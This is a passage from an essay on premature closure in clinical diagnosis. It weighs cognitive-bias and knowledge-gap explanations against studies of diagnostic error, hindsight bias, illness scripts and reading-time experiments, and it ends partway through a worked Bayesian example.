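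Experience may make the second failure more likely. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, observe that clinicians do most of their work through well-practised Type 1 processes and may become overconfident when a situation feels familiar. More situations feel familiar to a doctor with thirty years in practice than to a student. Her first impressions are also right more often, so she does not necessarily make more errors overall, but her medical knowledge may not protect her when a first impression is wrong.

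The effect of sleep loss also suggests that the fault lies in how clinicians use their knowledge. Croskerry and colleagues cite a study in which diagnostic failures among medical trainees rose fivefold after an amount of sleep loss common in hospitals. The trainees presumably knew just as much medicine when they were tired. But tiredness could make it harder to recall a disease as well as to check a diagnosis, so the result does not show that poor checking in particular caused the failures.

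If the fault is general, a reviewer needs to do more than list the facts that a doctor failed to collect. Croskerry and colleagues call such omissions proximal causes and look for distal ones, closer to the origin of the error. In the man's case, the doctor never asked about his stools (the proximal cause) because anchoring left her with no reason to ask (the distal cause). They propose looking for distal causes through a "cognitive autopsy", in which someone trained in interviewing and in the study of biases reconstructs what the clinician was thinking. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), an article in favour of teaching clinicians about bias, likewise calls it imperative to establish where and how the reasoning went wrong. Both proposals assume that a reviewer can tell afterwards which bias affected the clinician's reasoning.

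Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that errors come from both fast and slow thinking and arise because clinicians lack access to the right knowledge. This is the main rival to the bias explanation, which traces errors to fast thinking. Premature closure fits awkwardly with the simplest form of the bias explanation, because it happens while a clinician gathers and weighs evidence, and much of that work is deliberate. The doctor who attributes the man's pallor to poor circulation is reasoning slowly and consciously, but in defence of her first idea. Advocates of the bias explanation can account for her error by saying that clinicians sometimes use Type 2 thinking to defend a first impression when they should test it. If so, there is less reason to expect that more deliberate thought will correct the error.

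### A provisional diagnosis that became certain

A case in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) fits the bias explanation well. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and difficulty finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting three kinds of specialist, his doctors made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis and sent him home on steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system.

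He felt well for the next month, but repeated scans showed the masses growing. Four months after his first visit he returned disoriented and unable to speak or understand speech properly. A second biopsy revealed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Reviewers of his records found that his doctors had gradually come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain during the follow-up visits, although the new scans counted against it.

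Newman-Toker thinks the doctors gave too much weight to the man's improvement. Steroids relieve the symptoms of many conditions, including brain tumours surrounded by swelling. Suppose, with invented figures, that vasculitis starts out four times as likely as a tumour, and that 80% of patients with vasculitis and 70% of those with a tumour feel better on steroids. Feeling better then raises the probability of vasculitis only from 80% to 82%. If the masses keep growing in 10% of treated patients with vasculitis and 80% of those with a tumour, later scans showing growth lower that probability to 36%. A team that reasoned this way would have wanted another biopsy well before the man lost his speech.

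The doctors could have reasoned this way, and Newman-Toker suggests they didn't because physicians tend to be in one of two frames of mind. While they are making a diagnosis, they admit doubt about the disease, but once they begin treatment, they admit doubt only about whether the treatment will work. A physician who has begun treatment therefore takes a worsening scan to mean that the drugs are failing. Newman-Toker also blames poor communication. The pathologist had been unsure about the biopsy, but this doubt never properly reached the treating team, and the team's own doubts didn't reach the clinicians who followed the man up.

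### Reviews of known errors

A single case can illustrate an explanation, but measuring how often it applies takes many cases. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis made in life, hospitals' quality assurance work, and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, 33 of them fatally. For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to the error.

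In seven cases they found no fault with any person or system. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. System-related factors, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, contributed to 65% of cases, and cognitive factors, meaning faults in someone's thinking, to 74%. If both percentages refer to all 100 cases, 46 cases must have involved both kinds of factor, 28 only cognitive ones and 19 only system-related ones.

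The most common cognitive problems were in putting information together. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Croskerry and colleagues cite this result, along with three other studies, as evidence that gaps in knowledge are not a significant source of error. But they also mention a large review of American emergency departments that lists inadequate knowledge among the causes.

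Graber and colleagues found a cognitive origin for 74% of the diagnostic errors they studied, a figure that supporters of the bias explanation often quote. But their cognitive category covers more than bias. It includes faulty perception, for instance, and a doctor who fails to hear a heart murmur has not necessarily reasoned badly. It also lists errors from the use of heuristics, or mental shortcuts, separately from premature closure. The 74% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of these cases that involved bias than to an estimate of it. The cases were also not a random sample of errors, since many mistakes never lead to an autopsy or a report.

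Physicians describe their own errors in similar terms. *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (Ely, Kaldjian and D'Alessandro, 2012) reports a survey of 600 randomly chosen physicians in Iowa (200 family physicians, 200 general internists and 200 general paediatricians), who were each asked to describe one important missed or delayed diagnosis. Of these, 202 (34%) sent usable replies. Fifty of the patients had died and 24 had a permanent disability. In 70% of cases, the physician had first diagnosed a common, harmless condition, but the patient had an uncommon, serious one. The most frequent first diagnosis was a benign viral infection, and the most frequent correct diagnosis was cancer.

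The physicians were experienced, with an average age of about 52, and the diseases they missed most often were ones that every doctor knows. Yet 166 of the 202 (82%) said that they had not considered the correct diagnosis at the first encounter. They drew 254 lessons from their mistakes, and 62% of these concerned broadening the differential diagnosis. One physician who had mistaken a blood clot in the lungs for worsening asthma wrote, "Do not assume the obvious." Some also warned that there are limits, for example that ordering more tests is not really feasible.

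The 82% figure calls for some caution because the questionnaire asked for diagnoses that "did not cross your mind", which invited cases of this kind. Ely and colleagues checked whether the wording had also shaped the lessons. Among the 36 physicians who had considered the right diagnosis at first, 64% of the lessons concerned a broader differential diagnosis, compared with 61% among the rest, so the wording probably had little effect on the lessons.

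It is less clear that the survey is about premature closure at all. A physician who never thought of cancer may have stopped looking too soon, or may have searched her memory for some time without finding it. Only the 36 had certainly thought of the right diagnosis and then dropped it, so the bias explanation fits them best. For the others, it requires that the first diagnosis kept them from searching further, and a questionnaire filled in months or years later cannot test that.

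The missed diagnoses also did not fall into a few predictable patterns, with one disease regularly mistaken for another. Among the 27 patients with abdominal pain, the most common first diagnosis was gallbladder disease, which physicians suspected in four. Those four turned out to have pancreatitis, ovarian cancer, a blood clot in the lungs and shingles. Advocates of the bias explanation would expect such variety, because they attribute the errors to how physicians stop looking, whatever the disease. But 202 cases is a small sample for so many complaints and diseases, and Ely and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might have revealed common patterns.

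### Premature conclusions at every level of training

Both of these studies began with known errors. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, instead looked for premature closure in what participants wrote about the same three cases. Medical students, residents and physicians read summaries of the cases and wrote a complete and precise list of each patient's problems. These lists can reveal some premature conclusions. For example, if a summary mentions only breathlessness and swollen ankles, a participant who writes "heart failure" has concluded more than the findings support.

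Premature closure occurred frequently, and it seemed to be as common among physicians as among students. The physicians knew far more medicine, so similar rates fit the idea that premature closure is a general fault in reasoning. But with only three cases, a modest difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. Equal rates of premature closure also need not mean equal rates of error, since a physician who writes "heart failure" too soon may be right more often than a student who does the same.

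The people who scored the lists also agreed well about which conclusions were premature. This matters because reviewers of complete cases have found it much harder to agree about bias.

### Stopping after the first abnormality

Radiologists have long recognised a mistake closely related to premature closure, which they call satisfaction of search. A radiologist finds one abnormality on an image, stops looking, and misses a second. Newman-Toker defines the general form of this mistake, "search satisficing", as a tendency to stop searching once something is found. It differs from settling on a wrong diagnosis because the first finding may be entirely correct.

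Researchers can study satisfaction of search by adding the first abnormality to the image themselves. Berbaum and colleagues (2013) superimposed artificial nodules, small round spots of the kind that can indicate cancer, on chest scans. They found cases in which a radiologist identified one lesion and missed another.

The most informative comparison in such work is between the same scan with and without the added nodule, because it separates faults in searching from gaps in knowledge more clearly than most other designs do. Suppose, with invented figures, that radiologists detect a faint rib fracture in 70 of 100 scans, but in only 55 of the same scans when a nodule is added. The fractures are no fainter, and the radiologists know just as well what a fracture looks like, so something about finding the nodule must have made them miss 15 more.

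Comparing counts of missed fractures would not show why the radiologist missed them. The name suggests that she feels satisfied and stops searching, but she might keep looking and overlook the fracture because the nodule has drawn her attention away. The counts are also weak evidence about ordinary practice, where fewer scans may contain two unrelated abnormalities than in a set that researchers have prepared.

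Something similar may happen in intensive care. Croskerry and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies that compared intensive care diagnoses with autopsy results. About 28% of patients had a disease that their doctors had missed, and in 8% the missed disease may have caused or contributed to the death. Doctors most often missed common diseases, partly because these occur more often and partly because the doctors had focused on the patient's more complex illnesses. But researchers can't remove the complex illness to test whether doctors would then have found the common one.

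### Reviewers who know the outcome

The main objection to the evidence from known errors is that it is prone to hindsight bias. A reviewer who already knows that a diagnosis was wrong will look for faults in the reasoning, and may find some that she would have overlooked if the patient had recovered. Even Newman-Toker, who blames bias for many errors, warns that this is a substantial risk in reviews of past cases.

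Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested the objection by experiment. They recruited through the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members they expected to know a lot about cognitive bias. According to Jason Frank's summary in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, from a podcast that one of the investigators co-hosts, 113 people responded, 71 met the criteria and 37 took part. Each of the 37 physicians read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. Half the cases had an ending that implied the clinician's diagnosis was correct, and half had one that implied it was wrong. The researchers had written both kinds of ending for the cases, so they could change the outcome without changing the clinician's reasoning.

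| | Ending implied a correct diagnosis | Ending implied a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of biases reported per case | 1.75 | 3.45 |
| Reviewers who judged that there was a diagnostic error | 8% | 60% |

The reviewers reported about twice as many biases when the ending was bad. They reported each bias 73% to 125% more often, so the increase was not due to one or two popular labels.

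The reviewers also failed to agree on which biases a case contained. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The values ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If two reviewers each reported anchoring in half of all cases, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing independently, and about 52% of the time with a kappa of 0.044.

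In *Premature closure?*, a commentary that accompanied the study, Dhaliwal (2017) writes that when a physician makes a difficult diagnosis from a few pieces of information, her colleagues call her brilliant. If the diagnosis is wrong, they call the same process premature closure. A reader's response praised the commentary for refuting "the hypothesis of special cause", the belief that the thinking behind a wrong answer must differ in kind from the thinking behind a right one.

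Premature closure is especially open to this criticism. Any clinician who settles on a wrong diagnosis has either stopped considering the right one or never considered it. A reviewer who knows the right answer will naturally see it as a reasonable alternative that the clinician should have kept in mind. Unless the reviewer can say how long the clinician should have kept looking, given what she knew at the time, the label adds little beyond the fact that she was wrong.

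The objection also applies to the study by Graber and colleagues, who knew that all 100 diagnoses were errors. If hindsight inflated their counts as much as it did in the experiment, the true share of errors involving cognitive factors is below 74%. Their ranking of causes might be more reliable than the counts, because hindsight raised every bias by a roughly similar amount in the experiment. An increase like that would mainly reorder causes whose counts were already close. But a reliable ranking also requires reviewers to apply the labels in the same way, and the physicians in the experiment did not.

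Advocates of the bias explanation have several answers. The study was small, and its investigators acknowledge that the cases may have lacked detail and that the literature defines biases loosely. Ambiguous cases are also the hardest to agree on. A reviewer of a short written case sees only part of the clinician's reasoning, so a bad outcome gives some reason to suspect a hidden fault. That might excuse some of the increase in reported biases, but it does not explain why reviewers who shared the suspicion pointed to different faults.

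Another reply is that reviewers need to question the clinician, as a cognitive autopsy requires. The physicians in the experiment had no clinician to question. An interview might well reveal more than a written case, but by then the clinician usually knows the outcome, which may affect how she remembers her reasoning. Years before the experiment, Croskerry (2009), in *Context Is Everything or How Could I Have Been That Stupid?*, conceded that no retrospective investigation can faithfully reconstruct the context in which people made their decisions.

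The best reply may be that poor agreement among reviewers does not show that biases are absent. The experiment undermines the practice of diagnosing bias by looking back at a case, but some of the evidence for bias does not depend on that practice. In the study by Voytovich and colleagues, the people scoring the lists could compare each conclusion with the findings in the summary, which probably helped them to agree. In the experiments on satisfaction of search, the investigators know beforehand what is in each image and only have to count what the radiologists miss.

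## Premature closure as a lack of knowledge

The bias explanation holds only if the doctor knew enough to make use of the breathless man's pale eyelids. Norman and two researchers in Rotterdam, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, instead think clinicians settle on a wrong diagnosis mainly because they don't understand well enough the findings that distinguish it from similar diseases. A doctor might describe anaemia well in an exam but never have learned how much more strongly pale eyelids suggest anaemia than heart failure.

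On this view, stopping early results from the problem rather than causing it. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) attribute stopping early to physicians' confidence in a misleading first hypothesis, and they say physicians are open to being misled because they lack knowledge. In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) agrees that premature closure is a convenient label for how a clinician reaches a wrong diagnosis.

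### Illness scripts and discriminating findings

Researchers first tried to measure expert knowledge with a memory test borrowed from chess. Expert players who see a mid-game position for five seconds can typically put about 80% of the pieces back from memory. Norman reports that most attempts to find a similar memory advantage in medicine failed, perhaps because a physician gains little from remembering every detail of a case. Researchers therefore began to study how clinicians organise what they know.

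One proposal was the illness script, a clinician's stored knowledge of who gets a disease, how it arises and what it looks like. Barrows and Feltovich introduced the idea and thought of a script as a story about a typical case. A script for heart failure might begin with an older person who has had a heart attack. The weakened heart pumps poorly, fluid backs up, and the patient becomes breathless and gets swollen ankles. In Schmidt and colleagues' theory, medical students start with the mechanisms of disease, then form scripts, and later add memories of individual patients.

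A script can be accurate and still be of little use for telling two diseases apart. In aortic stenosis, for example, something obstructs the blood leaving the left side of the heart. The valve itself is too tight in the common valvular form, while the obstruction lies just below the valve in the rarer subvalvular form. Both can produce a murmur and a vibration that the doctor can feel through the chest, so these findings do little to distinguish them. A tight valve usually also clicks as it opens, which does not happen in the subvalvular form. The click is therefore a discriminating finding, meaning one that is much more common in one disease than in a similar one.

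Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of children with aortic stenosis have the valvular form and 20% have the subvalvular form. A murmur that is equally common in both leaves the odds of the valvular form at 4 to 1. If the click is missing in 10% of children with the valvular form and 95% of those with the subvalvular form, its absence multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.95, and the probability of the valvular form falls from 80% to about 30%.

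A doctor who has never learned what the click means stays at 80%. A colleague who knows would think she is anchoring on her first idea, although she may have responded sensibly to every finding she understood. More time to think would not help her much, because nothing she knows connects the missing click with a different disease.

Knowing the mechanism can help a clinician remember such connections. Norman describes an experiment by Woods in which some participants learned why a disease produces its symptoms and others only memorised the symptoms. A week later, diagnostic accuracy had fallen among those who memorised the symptoms but not among those who learned the explanation.

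### Students and heart specialists on the same cases

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues (1984) studied this kind of knowledge in doctors and students who diagnosed children with heart defects. LCS stands for "logical competitor set", their name for a group of diseases that are easy to confuse. The 12 participants, at the University of Minnesota, ranged from medical students who had just finished a six-week course to faculty members with more than 20 years in paediatric cardiology. Each read the records of four real patients aloud, one finding at a time, and said what they were thinking.

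The researchers chose some of the cases because early findings pointed strongly to a common disease and later ones counted against it. Everyone correctly diagnosed the one straightforward case. The results for the other three were as follows.

| Group | Children with heart defects each had treated | Correct diagnoses on the three harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 students | 25–30 | 1 of 12 |
| 4 trainees | about 150 | 5 of 12 |
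| 2 senior fellows | about 400 | 2 of 6 |
| 2 faculty members | 5,000–10,000 | 5 of 6 |

One of these patients had subvalvular aortic stenosis. The vibration suggested the valvular form, but the next finding was the absence of a click. Eight of the 12 participants still gave valvular stenosis as their final diagnosis. Six of the eight never mentioned the subvalvular form, though all six could describe it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. They had a script for the right disease, but nothing in the case brought it to mind.

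This may be why Graber and colleagues so rarely blamed inadequate knowledge for diagnostic errors. A physician who can describe a disease on request does not seem to lack knowledge of it. Feltovich and colleagues would say she lacks a connection between that disease and its look-alikes, and a reviewer could easily miss this gap.

The eight participants made different errors about the missing click. Two students wrongly thought its absence supported valvular stenosis. A student and a trainee did not relate its absence to the disease. The other four recognised that it counted against valvular stenosis but kept the diagnosis.

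Two of those four, a student and a trainee, were reassured when the X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The student suggested that whoever examined the child might have misjudged the click. Both participants seem to have relied on a false belief that the enlarged aorta caused the click, though their reaction looks like a clear case of confirmation bias. Given that belief, they would no longer have needed to hear the click once they had seen the aorta on an X-ray. The tight valve causes both the click and the enlargement. Feltovich and colleagues traced the false belief to the participants' introductory textbook, which stated or strongly implied it.

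The knowledge explanation fits the remaining two, the senior fellows, less well. One had considered all three forms of aortic stenosis, including a form in which the obstruction lies above the valve, and had compared them against several findings. Both fellows correctly judged that the missing click counted against the valvular form. They may have underestimated how strongly it did, which would still be a gap in knowledge, but the study offers no direct evidence of that. An advocate of the bias explanation could reasonably cite both fellows as examples.

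Participants made subtler mistakes on the other hard cases. One five-year-old had a defect in which all the veins from the lungs drain into the wrong side of the heart. A trainee considered this diagnosis but rejected it because she believed that no patient could have the defect at that age. In the third hard case, a heart tracing slightly favoured the wrong disease according to the textbook rule, and three of the four trainees chose that disease. The specialists who commented on the tracing thought it was not abnormal enough to support that diagnosis. The trainees had applied the rule they had learned, but it was too crude.

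One of the two faculty members usually raised several similar diseases together and compared them as new findings came in, while the other tended to concentrate on a single disease. When he read about the vibration in the first case, he said, "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis." As soon as he read that there was no click, he switched to the two rarer forms. His first remark alone might have sounded like premature closure, but his early commitment did little harm because he knew which finding would refute it and which diseases to consider next.

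The study had 12 participants, so the differences between groups are only suggestive. The senior fellows did no better than the trainees. Everyone received the same findings in the same order, so the study cannot show whether better knowledge leads clinicians to ask better questions. Norman warns more generally that experts probably have more of every kind of knowledge than novices, so a difference in one kind does not prove that it makes experts more accurate.

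Joseph and Patel (1990) reduced this problem by giving a case of hormonal disease to endocrinologists, who specialise in such diseases, and to cardiologists, who do not. Both groups picked out the important findings. The endocrinologists reached accurate hypotheses early and spent the rest of the case refining them, while the cardiologists had more difficulty ruling out alternatives. Both groups had completed specialist training, so the difference is hard to attribute to general clinical experience. But the cardiologists' difficulty was in narrowing the list of diagnoses, which is the opposite problem to premature closure.

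In *Hypothesis Generation and the Coordination of Theory and Evidence*, Arocha and Patel found that the earliest novices sometimes ignored contradictory findings or reinterpreted them to save a first hypothesis. Advanced novices began with several hypotheses and narrowed them to one coherent diagnosis. Such improvement so early in training suggests that mishandling contradictory evidence is not simply a human failing. Still, a novice may reinterpret a finding because she wants to keep her hypothesis or because she misunderstands the finding. The two participants who misunderstood the click show how hard it is to tell which without asking the novice what she believes.

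### Teaching doctors how similar diseases differ

When a study compares people who already differ in knowledge, something else may explain the difference in their accuracy. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to change what doctors knew. They tested whether learning discriminating findings would protect doctors from availability bias a week later. Availability bias means judging a diagnosis likely because it comes to mind easily, for example after just seeing a patient with it.

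The study included 91 second-year residents in internal medicine at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. One group trained for two hours on written cases of diseases that cause long-lasting diarrhoea, and the other on cases of diseases that cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. For each case, residents proposed a diagnosis and then compared it with alternatives. They listed the findings for and against each disease, and any expected findings that were missing, then identified the findings that best distinguished the diseases. Finally, they compared their answers with those of four expert internists and marked the distinguishing findings they had overlooked.

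A week later, in what they thought was an unrelated study, the residents judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in each of several cases. For some residents, one of the cases was inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. For the others, it was viral hepatitis, a liver infection that causes jaundice. All the residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but none was the disease it resembled. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

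The scores are easiest to understand when sorted by whether the resident had trained on that group of diseases and whether the resident had just seen a misleading look-alike.

| Average accuracy | After a misleading look-alike | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered in the resident's training | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Diseases not covered | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Training on the relevant diseases raised residents' accuracy by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) when they had first seen a misleading look-alike. Residents with this training also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often, in an average of 0.30 of the three cases, compared with 0.60 for residents without it.

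Every resident had practised the same method of comparing diagnoses for the same length of time, and only the diseases differed. Those who practised on jaundice did less well with diarrhoea than those who had practised on diarrhoea, so the benefit must have come from something specific to the diseases they had studied rather than from a general habit of considering alternatives.

The experiment gives good evidence that the training helped residents diagnose the diseases it covered, but weaker evidence that it helped most when something had misled them. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training protected residents against bias, because accuracy rose by 0.16 after a misleading look-alike and by only 0.05 without one. But if training had helped equally in both situations, the residents whose training matched the misleading case and those whose training did not would have had the same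 average accuracy over all six cases, because each resident had trained on three of them. The averages were 0.38 and 0.33, and the researchers found that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

The training may also have done more than teach discriminating findings, because residents had worked on the same diseases a week before and the right diagnoses may have come to mind more easily. The study could have tested this by including a group that studied the same cases without comparing the diagnoses. The trained residents did better, but they still scored only 0.40 on these deliberately difficult cases.

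A second experiment, reported in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), measured knowledge of discriminating findings directly. Sixty-two residents at a Rotterdam hospital first saw cases that could mislead them, then diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen. They were then tested on their knowledge of the diseases. For each disease, they saw 24 findings one by one and had at most two seconds to decide whether each belonged to it. The researchers split the residents into a higher and a lower half by their accuracy on the discriminating findings.

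The lower half wrongly gave a diagnosis from the earlier cases an average of 0.97 times across the four similar cases, compared with 0.35 times for the higher half. When no similar disease had come up earlier, the two halves made these mistakes about equally often (0.61 and 0.52 times). The two halves also reported similar amounts of clinical experience, so years of practice do not explain the gap.

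The more knowledgeable half of the residents and the less knowledgeable half both spent about 79 seconds on each case that resembled an earlier one. If the more knowledgeable residents had resisted the misleading diagnosis by thinking harder, they would probably have taken longer. But time is a rough measure of thought, and some residents may have used the same 79 seconds better than others.

The researchers did not assign residents to have more or less knowledge, so Norman's warning about experts applies here too. A resident who knows the discriminating findings may also know more about the diseases in other ways, or may be more careful. Residents also took the test after working on the cases, which could have affected their answers. The Brazilian experiment does not have these weaknesses, but it could not separate the effect of learning discriminating findings from the effect of other things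 that residents learned. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that knowledge of particular diseases protects less experienced doctors from at least one kind of misleading influence. However, both used written cases that already contained the necessary findings, and neither included senior physicians.

### Experience and changing one's mind

The evidence does not clearly show that clinicians with long experience are the least prone to premature closure, as one might expect if knowledge protects against it. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an earlier experiment on availability bias with 18 first-year and 18 second-year physicians. Seeing a similar case beforehand misled the second-year physicians but had no significant effect on the first-year ones. Perhaps a doctor must know a disease fairly well before a single example makes her diagnose it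 too readily. If so, a little more knowledge can increase the risk of error until she has also learned how the disease differs from others.

Eva and Cunnington (2006) asked whether practice makes physicians more susceptible to premature closure. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on skill and ageing, they found that older physicians gave more weight to information presented early in a case. Overconfidence from experience could explain this, but so could a slowing of deliberate thinking with age. Giving early information more weight also doesn't necessarily make a physician less accurate, since that information may point to the right disease.

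In a later experiment, *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) examined what happens when physicians change their minds. They showed 256 practising physicians a simulated patient who might have coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The physicians gave their impression halfway through and answered further questions at the end. According to the review of skill and ageing, more experienced physicians were more accurate.

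The less experienced physicians changed their diagnosis more often. According to a summary of the study by ALiEM, a website for emergency physicians, this was a disadvantage because coronary heart disease was the preferred diagnosis and many physicians already had it in mind. Among those who initially favoured another diagnosis, more and less experienced physicians switched to coronary heart disease about equally often. Experience therefore seems to have made physicians less likely to abandon a good diagnosis without making them less likely to correct a poor one.

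Willingness to change a diagnosis is a poor measure of good reasoning. Suppose that 80 of 100 physicians start with the right diagnosis and 20 with a wrong one. If 10% of each group switch, eight physicians become wrong and only two become right. Switching helps only if physicians do it more readily when they are wrong than when they are right, which requires knowing which findings should prompt the change. But Eva and colleagues used a single patient problem, so their result may not hold when the first impression misleads most physicians.

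Experienced specialists can revise a first impression when they have reason to. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, gave ten kidney cases to nine kidney specialists and six residents. Participants made an initial diagnosis from the presenting features and then analysed the remaining data by a set method. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the residents' from 40.0% to 70.0%. Much of this gain may have come from the extra data, but the specialists can't have clung to their first ideas in most cases.

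Older doctors, however, perform worse in a variety of ways on most of the evidence, according to the review of skill and ageing, although experience may offset some of the decline. Years in practice are also a crude measure of the knowledge Norman, Schmidt and Mamede have in mind. A family doctor might see thousands of breathless patients and rarely learn which ones she misdiagnosed. She would gain plenty of examples of heart failure, but some of those patients would have had something else, and she would learn little about the findings that should have changed her mind.

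### Where the two explanations disagree

The knowledge explanation predicts that premature closure depends on the disease. A doctor who knows the discriminating findings for kidney disease but not for heart murmurs in children should keep an open mind about the first and close too early on the second. The bias explanation also allows for some variation, since doctors may judge familiar problems quickly, but it gives no reason to expect that learning about jaundice will help only with jaundice. The Brazilian experiment supports the knowledge explanation on this point.

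The explanations also differ on what happens when a doctor slows down. If she has the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it, checking her diagnosis should often correct it. If she doesn't know what a missing click means, she can reread the case and become more confident in the wrong answer. The Rotterdam residents who knew less spent as long on the misleading cases as the others did but made more mistakes.

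If a doctor knew that a finding distinguished between the possible diagnoses, noticed it and still disregarded it, that would support the bias explanation. The senior fellows in Minnesota came close to doing this. Defenders of the knowledge explanation can reply that the fellows' knowledge was too weak or poorly organised, but if they say this about every such doctor, no error could ever count as evidence against their explanation. Researchers therefore have to measure what a doctor knows separately from whether she gets the case right. The Rotterdam experiment did so, and the more knowledgeable residents gave the misleading diagnosis no more often after seeing a similar case than without one. Neither experiment tested whether such knowledge still protects a doctor who is exhausted or has already spent a month treating the patient for the wrong disease.

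## Does stopping early cause the wrong diagnosis?

Suppose a doctor treats a man for heart failure and never finds his bleeding ulcer. Stopping too soon explains her error if looking longer, with the same knowledge and the same patient, would have made her more likely to find the ulcer. If she would have read every remaining result and still chosen heart failure, "premature closure" only describes the error.

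Reviews of past errors can't show whether stopping early caused the wrong diagnosis, because reviewers don't see what would have happened if the doctor had kept looking. Reviewers may also mistake gaps in knowledge for premature closure. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* suggests that Graber and colleagues may have made this mistake because they had less detail about how each doctor reasoned. Faulty knowledge or skills caused errors far more often among the students than among Graber's internists, but this could also be because students know less.

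### Measuring closure by reading time

Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe premature closure as it happened. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 vignettes based on real patients. Some versions included a striking detail that points to a wrong diagnosis (a "salient distracting finding"). In one vignette, a 45-year-old lawyer who drinks heavily has pain in his upper abdomen. Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, has given him spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, an irregular liver, shrunken testicles and abnormal liver tests. He also mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student might conclude that the cancer has come back.

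Each vignette had three versions, with the distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or absent. Every student diagnosed four vignettes in each version and never saw the same patient twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and students moved on when they were ready. The researchers divided the time spent on each screen by the number of words on it. Two experts scored each diagnosis 1, 0.5 or 0, and noted which wrong answers were probably due to the distracting finding.

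| Salient distracting finding | Accuracy | Diagnoses it suggested | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

On these averages, an early distracting finding reduced accuracy by 59% and a late one by about 38%. (The paper's text gives 61% and 36%, which do not quite match its tables.) The misleading diagnosis became about 2.6 times as common with an early distracting finding and 2.3 times as common with a late one. The text calls this an increase of around 60%, apparently because it divides the difference by the higher figure instead of the lower one. Reading time per word fell by 11% with an early finding and by 5.5% with a late one, but only the 11% reduction was statistically significant.

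The researchers measured how long students took because two explanations of the error predict opposite results. If the distracting finding makes students weigh two hypotheses against each other, they should take longer. If students accept the first plausible diagnosis and pay less attention to the rest of the case, they should finish sooner. The students finished sooner, so Al Essa and colleagues concluded that they had observed premature closure directly.

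The physical examination gives the clearest sign of this. Students spent 16% less time per word on the physical examination screen when the case included an early distracting finding (0.410 seconds, compared with 0.486 without one). The finding came before that screen, so the text on it was presumably the same in both versions. The differences in time on the laboratory results could have been due to chance.

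The evidence that only an early distracting finding shortens reading is weaker. The average reading time with a late finding was exactly halfway between the times with an early finding and with none. A late finding also leaves little text for a student to hurry through. Yet late findings still lowered accuracy considerably, after students had read most of the case. Hurried reading can't be the main explanation for those errors, though a student could still have stopped considering alternatives once she reached the last lines.

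The paper also compares only averages for each version. It does not report whether the students who read a vignette quickly were the ones who misdiagnosed it. A distracting finding might make some students hurry and lead others to the wrong disease, and the averages would look the same as if the same students had done both.

Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. A student who is looking only for signs of returning cancer might read the examination quickly without having stopped her investigation. They also point out that their instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as fast as possible without compromising accuracy, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". Experienced doctors might also respond differently. These students averaged only 0.27 even without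 a distracting finding, so many probably didn't know enough to reach the right diagnosis however long they read.

### What a rational reader would conclude

In a commentary published in August 2026, Norman offered an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Students could not know that the researchers meant one finding to mislead them. They saw it as another fact about the patient, and because the finding is more common in the wrong disease, a rational reader should think that disease more likely.

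Bayes's theorem shows what this means for the lawyer. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that cirrhosis is 50 times as common as returning prostate cancer among men with his kind of pain. Every man whose prostate cancer has returned had the cancer before, and suppose that all of them had an operation for it, compared with 2% of men with cirrhosis. The operation then multiplies the odds of cirrhosis by 0.02. Suppose also that the findings from the examination and blood tests are eight times as common in cirrhosis, so they multiply the odds by 8. The final odds are

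operation read first: 50 × 0.02 × 8 = 8

operation read last: 50 × 8 × 0.02 = 8

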